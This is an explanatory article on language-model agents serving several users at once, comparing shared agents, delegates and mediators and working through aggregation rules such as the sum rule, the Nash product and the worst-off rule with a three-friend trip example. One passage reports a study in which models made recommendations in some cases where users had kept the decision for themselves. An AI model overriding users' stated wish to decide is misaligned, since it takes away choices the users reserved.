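# AI agents acting for several people: learning preferences, settling conflicts and scoring group utility

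## What it means to act for several users at once

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions as well as write text, such as searching for flights, sending messages, changing a calendar or placing an order. Most agents work for one person at a time. Some now work for several people who want different things but need a single result, such as a trip, a meeting time, a shared budget or a group food order.

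The hard part of such a job is finding out what each person wants and deciding what to do when they can't all have it. The individual steps are often easy. A model that can book a hotel room for one traveller can book rooms for three. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses tasks in which current models could handle each request on its own, so that differences between its set-ups would come from coordination.

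### A trip for three

Three friends, Ana, Ben and Chloe, want to go away together for a weekend and have four options. The table gives each friend's *utility* for each option, which is a number for how good the option is for them, with higher numbers being better.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Coast | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Lake | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Park | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Staying home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

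The friends are the *users*, the people an agent acts for and whose preferences count. Economists and many papers on AI use the term "principals". Each trip is a possible *joint plan*, a single outcome that binds or affects every user in the group.

Staying home is the *fallback*, the outcome each user gets if the group reaches no agreement, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. All three friends prefer any of the four trips to staying home, though Chloe only barely prefers City. The example assumes that nobody goes unless everybody agrees, but real groups are more complicated. If Ana and Ben would happily go to the city without Chloe, their fallback is a trip for two and hers is a weekend alone, which gives her much less bargaining power.

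Of the four trips, Park is a *dominated plan*, meaning that the group could replace it with another that is better for someone and worse for no one. Ana gets 6 from Lake and 2 from Park, while Ben and Chloe each get 5 from Lake and 2 from Park. Coast also dominates Park. City does not, because Chloe prefers Park to City, but one dominating plan is enough to rule Park out.

This check compares each friend's number for Lake only with that friend's own number for Park, so it works even if Ana's 6 and Chloe's 6 mean quite different things. It can't settle the choice among City, Coast and Lake, because every switch among them that helps one friend hurts another. That choice requires a rule for weighing one friend's gain against another's loss.

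An agent does not start with this table, and nobody else has all three columns either. Ana could fill in her own column, but only roughly and perhaps only after seeing the options.

### One agent, several agents or a go-between

The simplest arrangement is a *shared agent*, a single agent that serves everyone in a group. Ana, Ben and Chloe each tell it what they want, and it proposes or books a trip. Because it has all three users' preferences, it can find that Coast might suit everyone before anybody has suggested it. The drawback is that it serves people whose interests may conflict. When Chloe asks it whether to hold out for the lake, it is also working for Ana, who would like her to give in.

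In the second arrangement each person has a *delegate*, an agent that acts for one user and deals with the other users' agents. Paliskara and colleagues built teams of delegates that ran separately, each starting with only its own user's request. In one version the agents could message each other, and in another they could affect one another only by changing the shared budget, calendar or order. Chloe's delegate acts only for Chloe, but it has to learn about Ana and Ben through their delegates.

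*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. A failure of control occurs when an agent does not act in line with its own user's preferences, as when Chloe's delegate agrees to City because it took "somewhere lively" too literally. A failure of cooperation occurs when the agents do not work well together. Suppose all three delegates represent their users perfectly, but argue until the hotels by the lake and the coast fill up, and then settle for the park. All three users lose out, and more faithful delegates would not have prevented it.

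A *mediator* is an agent or person who helps the parties agree without representing any one of them. It can work between people or between their delegates, and it leaves the decision to them. A mediator can easily end up making the decision itself. Paliskara and colleagues added a "team lead" to some of their teams, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. One version could only advise, which comes close to mediation, although it was told to get the most value out of the shared budget rather than to find terms everyone would accept. The other version held the only tools that could change anything, so it was in effect a shared agent that heard from the users second-hand.

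Groups did worse with delegates than with one shared agent in all four environments that Paliskara and colleagues tested.

### Products that already do this

In a blog version of *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) point to three recent releases. The DoorDash CLI, a command-line tool from the food-delivery company, lets several people's agents add to one group cart. Slack Code brings coding agents into channels on Slack, the workplace chat service. OpenAI's "dots" give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates.

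The blog post treats all three as cases in which each agent acts for its own user. That fits the group cart well, since the cart is a joint plan that each agent edits for a different person. It fits Slack Code less well, because an agent that a whole team steers is closer to a shared agent. Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, describes channels in which entire teams watch, steer and review the agents' work, and Slack's help page presents these channels as a replacement for separate direct messages. *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work* (December 2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, announces another clear case of shared agents, which any teammate can redirect mid-task.

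Dots fall somewhere between personal assistants and delegates. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes them as persistent agents inside ChatGPT that retain context and keep working over time. He describes Space, launched alongside them, as a place like Google Drive for working with one's dot. A dot looks like a personal assistant, but once a colleague's dot starts work on the same document, it becomes a delegate, whether or not anybody designed it to negotiate.

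None of this shows that such use is common yet. According to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026), DoorDash told investors in August that shopping through agents had not yet made much difference to its business. Carts that several people's agents fill together are presumably even rarer.

### Three problems that look similar

An assistant can talk to many people and still have only one user. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to plan the weekend, and it messages Ben and Chloe to find out when they are free. Their answers limit what it can book, but their preferences don't count in their own right. If the City option is feasible, the assistant should choose it because Ana likes it best. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that most earlier work on systems with several participants treats the extra people as sources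 of information, not as users with goals of their own.

Teams of agents that share one goal pose a different problem. Researchers at Anthropic simulated a consultancy and a software team staffed by AI agents. They defined these "AI organizations" as systems whose agents take different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. When two of those agents disagree, one may be wrong about what serves the goal. But Ana's delegate and Chloe's delegate can know all the same facts about the city and the lake and still disagree without either being wrong.

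Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat one another as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Delegates are peers of that kind, so a good record on shared-goal teamwork is weak evidence of how well agents will do as delegates.

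The third neighbouring problem is haggling over a price. If a buyer will pay up to 100 for a bicycle and the seller will take anything above 60, every price in between leaves both better off than no sale. But each unit added to the price helps the seller exactly as much as it hurts the buyer, so no price in the range dominates another, and the two are only dividing the gain. A group plan usually involves dividing gains too, but some changes to it help everyone, such as going from Park to Lake. An agent that treats the trip as pure haggling and resists making any concession can miss such changes.

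The number of users also matters. A buyer and a seller can close a deal without anyone else's consent, and a whole market of AI agents, like the kind *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes, can run on such two-party deals. With three users, two can agree on something that the third has to live with, as Ana and Ben would immediately do with City.

### The problem as a formula

Yang and colleagues state the task of a shared agent as an optimisation problem:

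$$\text{choose } a \text{ from } \mathcal{F} \text{ to maximise } \; w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a)$$

Here $a$ is an action, such as booking the coast or passing on a message, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions the agent is allowed to take, and $N$ is the number of users. The utility of user $i$, $U_i$, depends on that user's private context $C_i$ (what only that user knows or has said in confidence) and level of authority $p_i$. The weight $w_i$, which is zero or more, sets how much the user counts. The agent multiplies each user's utility by its weight, adds the results and takes the action with the highest total.

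The agent may pick only from the permitted set $\mathcal{F}$, which depends on the information the group shares, $C^{\text{share}}$, and on an explicit policy $\Pi$. The policy contains two kinds of hard rule. *Precedence* rules forbid the agent to put a junior person's request ahead of a conflicting request from someone senior. *Access* rules forbid it to reveal private information to anyone the policy does not authorise. If Chloe has told the agent in confidence that she is short of money, it may count that against the city but may not explain to Ana why.

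As long as every weight is above zero, the formula never selects a plan that is dominated by another permitted plan, because switching to the other plan would raise at least one term of the sum and lower none. This rules out Park. The choice among the remaining plans depends on inputs that the formula takes as given.

The first of these is the weights. Yang and colleagues call them "externally specified", and in their own tests they fixed them in advance. One test ranks users strictly by authority, another uses a list of who may see what, and the third, on scheduling meetings, counts everyone equally. These tests measure whether a model obeys a stated policy. Yang and colleagues leave to future work how to combine preferences when nobody has stated a policy. They also warn that their fixed hierarchy is meant for testing, not as a recommendation. In real use, they say, authority should come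 from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on such things as ownership or consent, and users should be able to contest the result.

An office can base precedence rules on its organisation chart, but three friends have no such hierarchy, so the agent has only the weights to settle their conflicts. The company that makes the agent could set them, the friends could agree on them, or whoever is paying for the petrol could claim a larger share. Equal weights are neutral only if everyone's utilities are on the same scale. Doubling all of Chloe's numbers has the same effect on the total as doubling her weight, so a user who describes every preference in strong terms may gain influence that nobody decided to grant.

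The formula also assumes that the agent knows each user's utilities. In the tests, the designers wrote down each user's constraints and permissions beforehand, so they knew the right answer. A real agent has to infer utilities from a few vague messages, such as Chloe saying that she'd like something relaxing and doesn't mind too much.

The formula describes one decision-maker. When the friends have separate agents, each agent pursues only its own user's term in the weighted sum, and the joint plan results from their interactions. An observer can still use the sum to judge the plan.

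### Why language models start from one user

The formula needs a separate utility, private context and level of authority for each person, but the usual chat format for a language model has room for only one user. As Yang and colleagues explain, the standard template has one slot each for the system's general instructions, the user and the assistant's reply. Some formats add a slot for the developer, but that doesn't separate one end user from another. To put three friends into such a template, a programmer writes all their messages into the single user slot and labels each with the sender's name.

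The names are then part of the text like any other words. The structure of the input doesn't mark Chloe's remark about money as hers alone or give it a different status from Ana's remark about museums, so the model has to keep track of who said what, and who may hear it, from the text itself.

Training pushes in the same direction. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good replies to example prompts, one reply for each prompt. In a later stage, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies, $y^+$ (the one they prefer) and $y^-$, to a prompt $x$, and the developers fit a reward model $r$ that maximises

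$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

on average over all the comparisons, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then train the language model to earn a high reward. Each reply gets one number, whoever is asking.

Suppose that the two replies in the trip example recommend City and Lake, and that each of the three friends compares them once. Ana and Ben choose City, and Chloe chooses Lake. If $d$ is the reward for City minus the reward for Lake, the best fit maximises $2\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)$, which gives $\sigma(d) = 2/3$, or $d = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. City gets the higher reward, but the margin depends only on the fact that two of the three friends preferred it. The margin would be the same if Chloe's utility for City were 4 instead of 1, and it doesn't show which friend disagreed.

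It is less certain how much this explains. Training data includes many conversations in which groups argue about plans, and Yang and colleagues find that leading models have some ability to serve several users without special training. They also report that scheduling went markedly better when a single organiser stated the same constraints on behalf of all the participants, which suggests that keeping track of separate people is hard for models. But they tested existing models through existing interfaces, labelling the speakers in three different ways inside the one user slot. They did not train a model with a separate slot for each user, so it remains a conjecture that a better format would remove the difficulty.

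Some products supply part of the missing structure outside the model. Cursor runs its shared agents under team-owned accounts and applies each user's authorisation and billing to the work. This determines whose credentials the agent may use for a request, but not whose request should take priority when requests conflict.

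## What makes a plan good for the group

With equal weights, the formula of Yang and colleagues becomes the *sum rule*: choose the plan with the highest total utility. It has two main rivals. The *Nash product* multiplies the users' gains over their fallbacks, and the *worst-off rule* compares plans only by their least satisfied user. If $U_i(a)$ is user $i$'s utility from plan $a$ and $d_i$ is that user's fallback, the rules choose the plan that maximises

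$$\text{sum: } \sum_i U_i(a) \qquad\quad \text{Nash product: } \prod_i \big(U_i(a)-d_i\big) \qquad\quad \text{worst-off: } \min_i U_i(a)$$

The Nash product applies only to plans that leave nobody below their fallback, because multiplying two losses gives a positive number, just as multiplying two gains does. In the trip example every fallback is 0, so each person's gain equals their utility.

| Plan | Total | Product of gains | Lowest utility |
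|---|---|---|---|
| City | **20** | 90 | 1 |
| Coast | 19 | **216** | 4 |
| Lake | 16 | 150 | **5** |
| Park | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Each rule selects a different trip. Switching from Coast to City raises Ana's utility by 1 and Ben's by 3 but lowers Chloe's by 3, so the total rises by 1. The product depends on proportional changes. The same switch raises Ana's utility by a ninth and Ben's by half but cuts Chloe's to a quarter, so the product falls from 216 to 90. The worst-off rule ranks Lake above Coast because the lowest utility rises from 4 to 5, regardless of the 3 that Ana loses.

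Equality by itself is a poor goal. Park gives all three friends a utility of exactly 2, so it scores perfectly on any measure of equality, including the ratio of lowest to highest utility reported in some tests. Yet Coast and Lake are both better for everyone. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of resources such as grid capacity, gives the same warning about the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

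They also describe a family of rules between the sum and the worst-off rule. The simplest scores a plan as $(1-\gamma)$ times the average utility plus $\gamma$ times the lowest, where $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that someone has to choose. For the trip, City wins when $\gamma$ is below 0.1, Coast between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lake above 0.5.

### What an agent must know to use each rule

Small changes to the table show what each rule depends on.

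| Change to the original table | Sum | Nash product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | City | Coast | Lake |
| Multiply Chloe's numbers by 3 | Coast | Coast | Coast |
| Add 6 to all Chloe's numbers, including staying home | City | Coast | City |
| Raise Ben's fallback to 5 | City | City | Lake |

When Chloe's numbers triple, Coast has the highest total (27, against 22 for City and 26 for Lake) and the highest minimum (6, against 3 and 5). Every plan's product triples, so the ranking by product doesn't change. Adding 6 to each of her original numbers instead raises every plan's total by 6, so the sum rule's choice doesn't change either. But the worst-off rule now selects City, where the lowest utility is Chloe's 7, because Ben has only 6 at the coast and 5 at the lake.

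An agent can use the sum rule only if it knows that one unit of utility means the same for Ana as for Chloe. The worst-off rule requires it to know who is worse off, but not by how much. The Nash product requires neither comparison, but the agent must know everyone's fallback. Hall and colleagues organize the rules similarly and advise designers to decide what they can compare between people before choosing a rule.

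Whether the Nash product is the safe choice depends on why Chloe's numbers tripled. The product ignores that factor of three, which is useful because an agent rarely knows whether one person's "I'd love that" is stronger than another's. This protects Ana and Ben if Chloe simply uses bigger words, but if the weekend really matters three times as much to her, it discards what the friends would most want to know. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) discusses a car-charging example in which one driver's costs are three times as large because that driver needs the charge more urgently. Whether the factor should affect the decision depends on whether somebody has measured or reported it accurately. Similarly, *Rational Bargaining* (2026) points out that a rule that ignores scale must treat people who would pay very different prices for an item exactly like people who would pay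 the same price.

The Nash rule's protection against rescaling can also weaken in practice. Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026), in *FairFRESH*, built a system that divides a household's food among members with different diets. They prove that, of the three rules, only the exact Nash rule is unaffected by rescaling one member's utilities. Finding the exact optimum is too slow for large problems, so their system hands out one food at a time. It also adds a small constant to keep the calculation finite while somebody still has nothing. With those shortcuts, rescaling one member's utilities changed up to 1.5% of the assignments.

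### The price of a better fallback

Suppose Ben's brother invites him to stay that weekend, and Ben values the visit at 5. The trips are worth as much as before, but Ben's gain is now 4 from City, 1 from Coast and 0 from Lake, so the product is 40 for City, 36 for Coast and 0 for Lake. City has the highest product, so Ben's invitation lowers Chloe's utility from 4 to 1.

This makes sense as a prediction of bargaining, because Ben can walk away more easily and so can hold out for more. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) wanted to work out how much satisfaction rational bargainers should each expect from a deal. It is less clear that a friend asked to plan a fair weekend should let Ben's invitation affect the plan beyond making sure that he still wants to come.

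The result also depends on excluding lotteries, which Nash allowed. A coin toss between City and Coast would give Ana, Ben and Chloe average gains of 9.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The product of these gains is about 59, well above that of either trip on its own. On the original table, no lottery beats Coast. An agent that considers only definite plans can miss compromises like the coin toss.

In a product, the designer may have to decide what the fallback is. Hall and colleagues suggest benchmarks such as minimal service or whatever happens when the system fails. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) uses the average result of a random assignment. If the friends would otherwise pick one of the four trips at random, their fallbacks are 6.75 for Ana, 5.5 for Ben and 3 for Chloe. Only Coast gives each of them more than their fallback. An agent could learn the true fallbacks by asking, but people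 planning a holiday together seldom volunteer what they would do without the others.

### Harsanyi's case for adding

People don't think in units of utility, so the usual way to derive these numbers is from choices between lotteries. Chloe's 5 for Lake, 4 for Coast and 0 for staying home mean that she would be equally happy with Coast for certain or with an 80% chance of Lake and a 20% chance of staying home. Such choices determine the proportions within her column but not its unit, because 15, 12 and 0 describe the same choices.

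Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used lotteries to argue for adding. His aggregation theorem has three premises. Each person's preferences over lotteries follow the axioms of expected utility, which require a certain consistency in how people treat risk. The group's preferences follow the same axioms. And whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

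$$W(a) = w_1U_1(a) + w_2U_2(a) + \dots + w_NU_N(a) + c$$

This is because expected utility is linear in probabilities. A linear function that changes only when at least one of several other linear functions changes must be a weighted sum of them.

The theorem does not determine the weights. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) explains that stronger premises can make every weight positive, and unique for a given set of utility functions. But as the economist Amartya Sen objected, nobody can determine the weights independently of the utility functions they multiply, since rescaling a user's numbers has the same effect as changing that user's weight. In the original table, the group chooses City with equal weights, Coast if Chloe's weight is 3, and Lake if it is 5, and all three choices are consistent with Harsanyi's premises.

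Sen and John Weymark also dispute the step from lottery choices to well-being. If Chloe hates taking risks, she would give up a high chance of Lake to be sure of Coast. That raises her number for Coast, even if she would enjoy it no more than a bolder person would. The critics conclude that Harsanyi has shown how to add up these numbers but not that they measure how well people's lives go. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends him by arguing that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own, so the numbers can't be an inaccurate measure of it. The problem is fairly practical for a planning agent, because its numbers will mix enjoyment with caution in unknown proportions.

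The premise about the group is open to doubt too. If two plans have the same total but favour different friends, Harsanyi's group must be indifferent between picking one and tossing a coin to decide. Many people would think the coin toss is fairer. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), a 2013 paper by Yves Sprumont drops this premise and arrives at an egalitarian rule instead of a sum.

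One way to settle the weights is to rescale each person's numbers so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then add them up. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. On the trip table, City totals 2.20, Coast 2.37 and Lake 2.16, so Coast wins. Tripling Chloe's original numbers doesn't change these totals.

However, the scores now depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a spa weekend worth 10 to Chloe and 1 each to Ana and Ben. None of the rules so far would choose it. But Chloe's best option is now worth 10 instead of 5, so her scores for the other trips halve, and City overtakes Coast by 2.10 to 1.97, even though Chloe prefers Coast. Hall and colleagues object to normalising because anyone who can add or alter an option can change the ranking of the others. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* takes a more favourable view and lets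 the group's preferences depend on the options available.

### Nash's axioms and a rival

Nash's solution chooses the plan with the largest product of gains, and it is the only solution that satisfies four conditions he stated for two people. They never settle on a plan when another would be better for both. Rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change the plan they choose. If the situation is symmetric, both gain equally. If they would agree on a plan from a long list, they should also agree on it from any shorter list that includes it (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

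His proof also works for the three friends. Rescaling a person's scores doesn't change the choice, so we can divide Ana's column by 9, Ben's by 6 and Chloe's by 4, which makes Coast worth 1 to each. The new totals are 3 for Coast, 2.86 for City and 2.75 for Lake, and no lottery over the trips can total more than 3. We can then add imaginary options to make a symmetric list that includes every way of sharing a total of 3. Symmetry and efficiency require the friends to choose 1 each from this list, which is Coast. By independence, they must still choose Coast when the imaginary options are removed.

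That final step is the most disputed, because options that nobody chooses may still affect what people can reasonably demand. Suppose two friends have a shared plan worth 75 to each, and each also has a favourite plan worth 100 to them and nothing to the other. The shared plan has the highest product, 5,625, so they choose it. Then they find another plan, worth 100 to the first friend and 70 to the second. Its product is 7,000, so they switch, and the second friend loses 5, even though the most that friend could get when the first got 100 has risen from 0 to 70.

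Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with a condition that rules out such losses. Under their solution, everyone gets the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. A short list of plans rarely offers exactly equal fractions, so the natural version for the trip is to choose the plan whose smallest fraction is largest. The smallest fraction is 0.20 for City, 0.67 for Coast and 0.56 for Lake, so Coast wins. Kalai and Smorodinsky considered only two people. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended and modified their solution for larger groups.

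The spa changes the choice here too, but this time in Chloe's favor. Her best possible outcome is now 10, so Coast gives her only 0.4 of it and Lake gives her 0.5, which moves the choice to Lake. Adding the same unwanted option lowers Chloe's utility by 3 under relative utilitarianism and raises it by 1 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. An agent that uses either rule needs a principled way to decide which options to include.

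Nash also made the demanding assumptions that the parties are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences completely. Ana and Chloe may know each other well, but they don't know all of each other's preferences.

### If all the agent has is a ranking

People find it easier to rank trips than to score them. Ana and Ben rank City first, then Coast, Lake and Park. Chloe ranks Lake first, then Coast, Park and City. City beats every other trip by two votes to one, but the rankings don't show how close Chloe is to staying home.

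With other preferences, majority voting doesn't produce a winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) starts with an example that fits the trip. If Ana ranks City over Coast over Lake, Ben ranks Coast over Lake over City, and Chloe ranks Lake over City over Coast, then majorities prefer City to Coast, Coast to Lake, and Lake to City, so whichever option the friends choose, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

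Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no procedure for turning people's rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is always an ordering, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
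- No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.

The fourth condition is Arrow's version of independence, which the *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls controversial. The Borda count, a common way of voting with rankings, violates it. Under the Borda count, each friend gives 3 points to their favourite trip, 2 to the next, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. City and Coast tie at 6. If Park, which nobody would choose, is removed, City wins by 4 points to 3. Whether this is a defect is debatable, since Chloe's ranking of City below even Park was arguably a useful clue to how much she dislikes City.

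Arrow's restriction to rankings is just as contentious. He saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's, so he thought information about the strength of preferences was useless. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising escape from the theorem is to drop this restriction and use richer information. People constantly make rough comparisons of each other's well-being. For example, Ana can probably see that Chloe would be miserable in the city and that Ben would be only a little disappointed at the coast.

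The friends could also drop the requirement that the procedure handle every possible combination of rankings, since they are planning only one weekend. A company whose agent will serve thousands of groups can't drop it as easily.

An agent that has only rankings can make assumptions about the utilities behind them. *Optimal Voting* (2026) derives the best way to award points for each position in a ranking and finds that it depends on whether the goal is to maximise the sum of utilities, their Nash product or the worst-off person's utility, so the designer still has to choose between these goals. In large groups, a good way to protect the worst-off is to let everyone vote against their least favourite option. For the trip, that eliminates Park and City and leaves a tie between Coast and Lake.

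The welfare lost when an agent ignores strength of preference varies. *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice* (Eraslan, Fox and He, 2026) estimates this loss for 898 students choosing among 11 schools in Seattle. Using strength as well as rank raised average welfare by the equivalent of making the average student 5.3 percentage points more likely to get their best school and 5.3 points less likely to get their worst. This gain is modest, but I would not expect the same figure for three friends who must all take the same trip, because the students could go to different schools.

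### The same rules in group recommenders

Designers of group recommender systems, which pick films, music or restaurants for several people, have used versions of these rules for decades under other names. *Group modeling* (Masthoff, 2004) compares ten such rules on one table of ratings for three television viewers, and four of them matter most here.

| Recommender rule | Equivalent | Trip chosen |
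|---|---|---|
| Average | Sum rule | City |
| Least misery | Worst-off rule | Lake |
| Average without misery | Sum rule with a minimum for each user | Depends on the minimum |
| Multiplicative | Nash product, if a rating of 0 means the fallback | Coast |

*Average without misery* removes every option that anyone rates below a threshold, then picks the remaining option with the highest average rating. With a threshold of 1 the friends go to the city, with 2, 3 or 4 to the coast, and with 5 to the lake. Any higher threshold removes every option. The rule is easy to explain, but it requires a 4 from Chloe to mean the same as a 4 from Ben. Masthoff warns that a 7 from someone who is always negative may be higher praise than a 9 from someone who likes everything.

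A typical failure of the average rule is that someone with unusual tastes may lose every time, while least misery can let one person's dislike block something that everybody else loves. PolyLens, which recommended films to small groups, used least misery. MusicFX, which chose the music in a company gym, used a form of average without misery.

Masthoff also gave 39 students the ratings and asked them to choose clips for the three viewers. Their choices resembled those of the average, least misery and average without misery strategies, and they cared about fairness and about sparing individuals misery. In a later experiment, participants put more weight than Masthoff expected on showing each viewer their favourite clip, even when another viewer hated it. That makes sense when a group watches several clips in an evening, because a bad one soon ends. A group that chooses repeatedly can also take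 turns. In simulations by Sathvik and colleagues, rotating shared meals over a week raised the worst-off member's utility by 38% compared with the best single meal.

### Whose preferences should count for more

A designer can give some users more influence by weighting their utilities more heavily in the sum rule or by raising their gains to a higher power in the Nash product. Hall and colleagues list possible reasons for doing this, including ownership, investment, priority and the number of people a participant represents. For example, if two investors divide a profit of 90 and one invested twice as much as the other, exponents of 2 and 1 give them 60 and 30, so both earn the same return per unit invested.

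Seniority settles little among friends, but temporary claims can be reasonable. Masthoff mentions giving someone more say on their birthday.

Payment is a weaker reason for giving someone more influence than it first appears. If Ana paid for the petrol and got a larger exponent in return, it would have to exceed nine before City had a higher Nash product than Coast, because she likes the two almost equally. She would gain little from the extra influence, and Chloe could lose a lot. Money can help more directly. Nash showed that when two parties can pay each other, and money is worth about the same to both, they should choose the plan with the highest total utility and share the gain equally. If the trip utilities were amounts of money, the three friends would go to the city, Ana would pay Chloe 3.33, Ben would pay her 2.33, and each would end up with 6.67. Many friends would find that awkward,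 but covering Chloe's train fare would have a similar effect.

Giving extra weight to the person most affected can count their stake twice. If Chloe is short of money and City would strain her budget, her utility of 1 for City should already reflect that. Under the sum rule, a weight for Chloe above 1.33 changes the choice to Coast, and a weight above 4 changes it to Lake. Extra weight is easier to defend under rules that ignore the scale of people's utilities, because those rules don't account for who has the most at stake.

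### Who should choose the rule

Most people who ask an agent to plan a weekend will not mention a rule for combining their preferences. If the agent produces a plan anyway, it chooses the rule for them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested how often this happens. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each received two users' numerical ratings of five options. In 1,200 of the 2,000 cases, the sum and worst-off rules favoured different options.

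When the prompt did not specify who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models chose an option in 93% to 98% of cases. When users said they wanted to decide themselves, the models almost never chose an option. They explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to decide. When users left the decision to the model, all three models chose an option every time.

The models' choices were inconsistent, though. When left to decide for themselves using artificial ratings, GPT picked the sum rule's option in 79% of cases, Claude in 53% and Qwen in 81%. With real film ratings, the shares were 58%, 41% and 86%. Rerunning an identical prompt changed the outcome in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Lack of skill doesn't explain this, since all three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use. Groups with the same preferences could therefore get different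 plans from different models, or even from the same model given the same prompt.

There is still a case for letting the agent choose the aggregation rule, because few people want to discuss rules before booking a hotel and different groups may suit different ones. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained language models on people's judgements of group recommendations and used the best model to choose among six rules for each group. In a study with 284 participants, its recommendations received the highest ratings for consensus, meaning how far the group would agree on them. But the participants were judging fictional groups of five choosing a restaurant, so the ratings don't show whether a real group member like Chloe would agree to spend a weekend in the city.

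Asking the group to choose a rule also has problems. Once Ana and Ben know the options, they can work out that the sum rule gives them City, and may argue for that rule just to get the trip they want. They may also be tempted to exaggerate their preferences to suit the rule. Friends who often travel together could agree on a rule before anyone knows the options, although Chloe might already suspect that her tastes will be in the minority.

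An agent can avoid many of these discussions by checking whether the choice of rule matters. If the plausible rules all select the same plan, it can propose that plan. If they disagree, it can describe the plans instead of the rules: City is the favourite of two friends but barely worthwhile for Chloe, Coast is a good second choice for everyone, and Lake is best for Chloe but requires Ana to give up the most. Models don't yet do this reliably. In Du's tests, when users had kept the decision for themselves but shared a favourite, the models made a recommendation in 83% to 100% of cases. When users had different favourites but both rules still selected the same option, Claude made a recommendation in 65% of cases, Qwen in 20% and GPT in 1%.

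## Learning what each user wants

The rules for choosing a trip all start from a table of utilities, which the agent has to fill in itself. It does this through *elicitation*, finding out each user's preferences by asking, offering choices or observing. A single mistake at this stage can make even a well-chosen rule pick a bad trip.

Suppose the friends' shared agent uses the Nash product and has every value right except Chloe's for City, which it estimates at 4 when it is actually 1. The agent calculates City's product as 10 × 9 × 4 = 360 and books the city because 360 is higher than Coast's 216, although City's true product is only 90. The Nash product normally protects someone in Chloe's position, but this error puts her on a trip she barely prefers to staying home.

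### What people can tell an agent

What Chloe tells the agent will usually take one of four forms.

| Form | What Chloe might say | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | "I can't spend more than 150" | Remove the plans that break the limit |
| Ranking | "Lake, then Coast, Park and City" | Find dominated plans and count votes |
| Rating | "Lake is a 9 and Coast is an 8" | Compare the sizes of her gains and losses |
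| Trade-off | "I'd sit on a train for another hour to save 20" | Predict how much she would like trips that she hasn't seen |

Hard limits are the easiest to apply because they require no comparison between people, but each friend's limits might allow several trips while all the limits together allow none. People also say "I can't" when they mean "I'd rather not", so an agent that takes every limit literally gives a veto to whoever states their preferences most firmly. The agent can ask which limit is flexible, relax one on its own judgement, or act on the limits as they stand. These options match the title of *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a paper on how language models reason about preferences.

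Ratings carry more information than rankings, but the agent also needs to know how each user would rate their fallback. Suppose Chloe rates Lake 9 out of 10, Coast 8, Park 6 and City 5. Each rating is her original utility plus 4, because she would give staying home a 4. If the agent assumes she rates staying home 0, it calculates a product of 450 for City and 432 for Coast, and picks City. It could avoid this mistake by asking her to rate staying home too, then subtracting that rating from the others.

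Trade-offs become useful when there are too many plans to rate. If a trip has five features, such as the place and the type of room, and each has four possible values, there are 1,024 different trips. The usual shortcut, which Keeney and Raiffa set out in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, is to give each feature its own value and add the values up:

$$U(a) = v_1(a_1) + v_2(a_2) + \dots + v_5(a_5)$$

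Here $a_k$ is the plan's value on feature $k$, and $v_k$ is how much the user likes that value. The agent needs only 15 numbers for each person, three for each feature, because it can set the score of the fourth value to zero and score the other three relative to it. But the formula assumes that features don't interact. If Chloe would pay extra for a balcony at the coast but not in the city, the agent has to treat place and room as a pair, which takes more questions.

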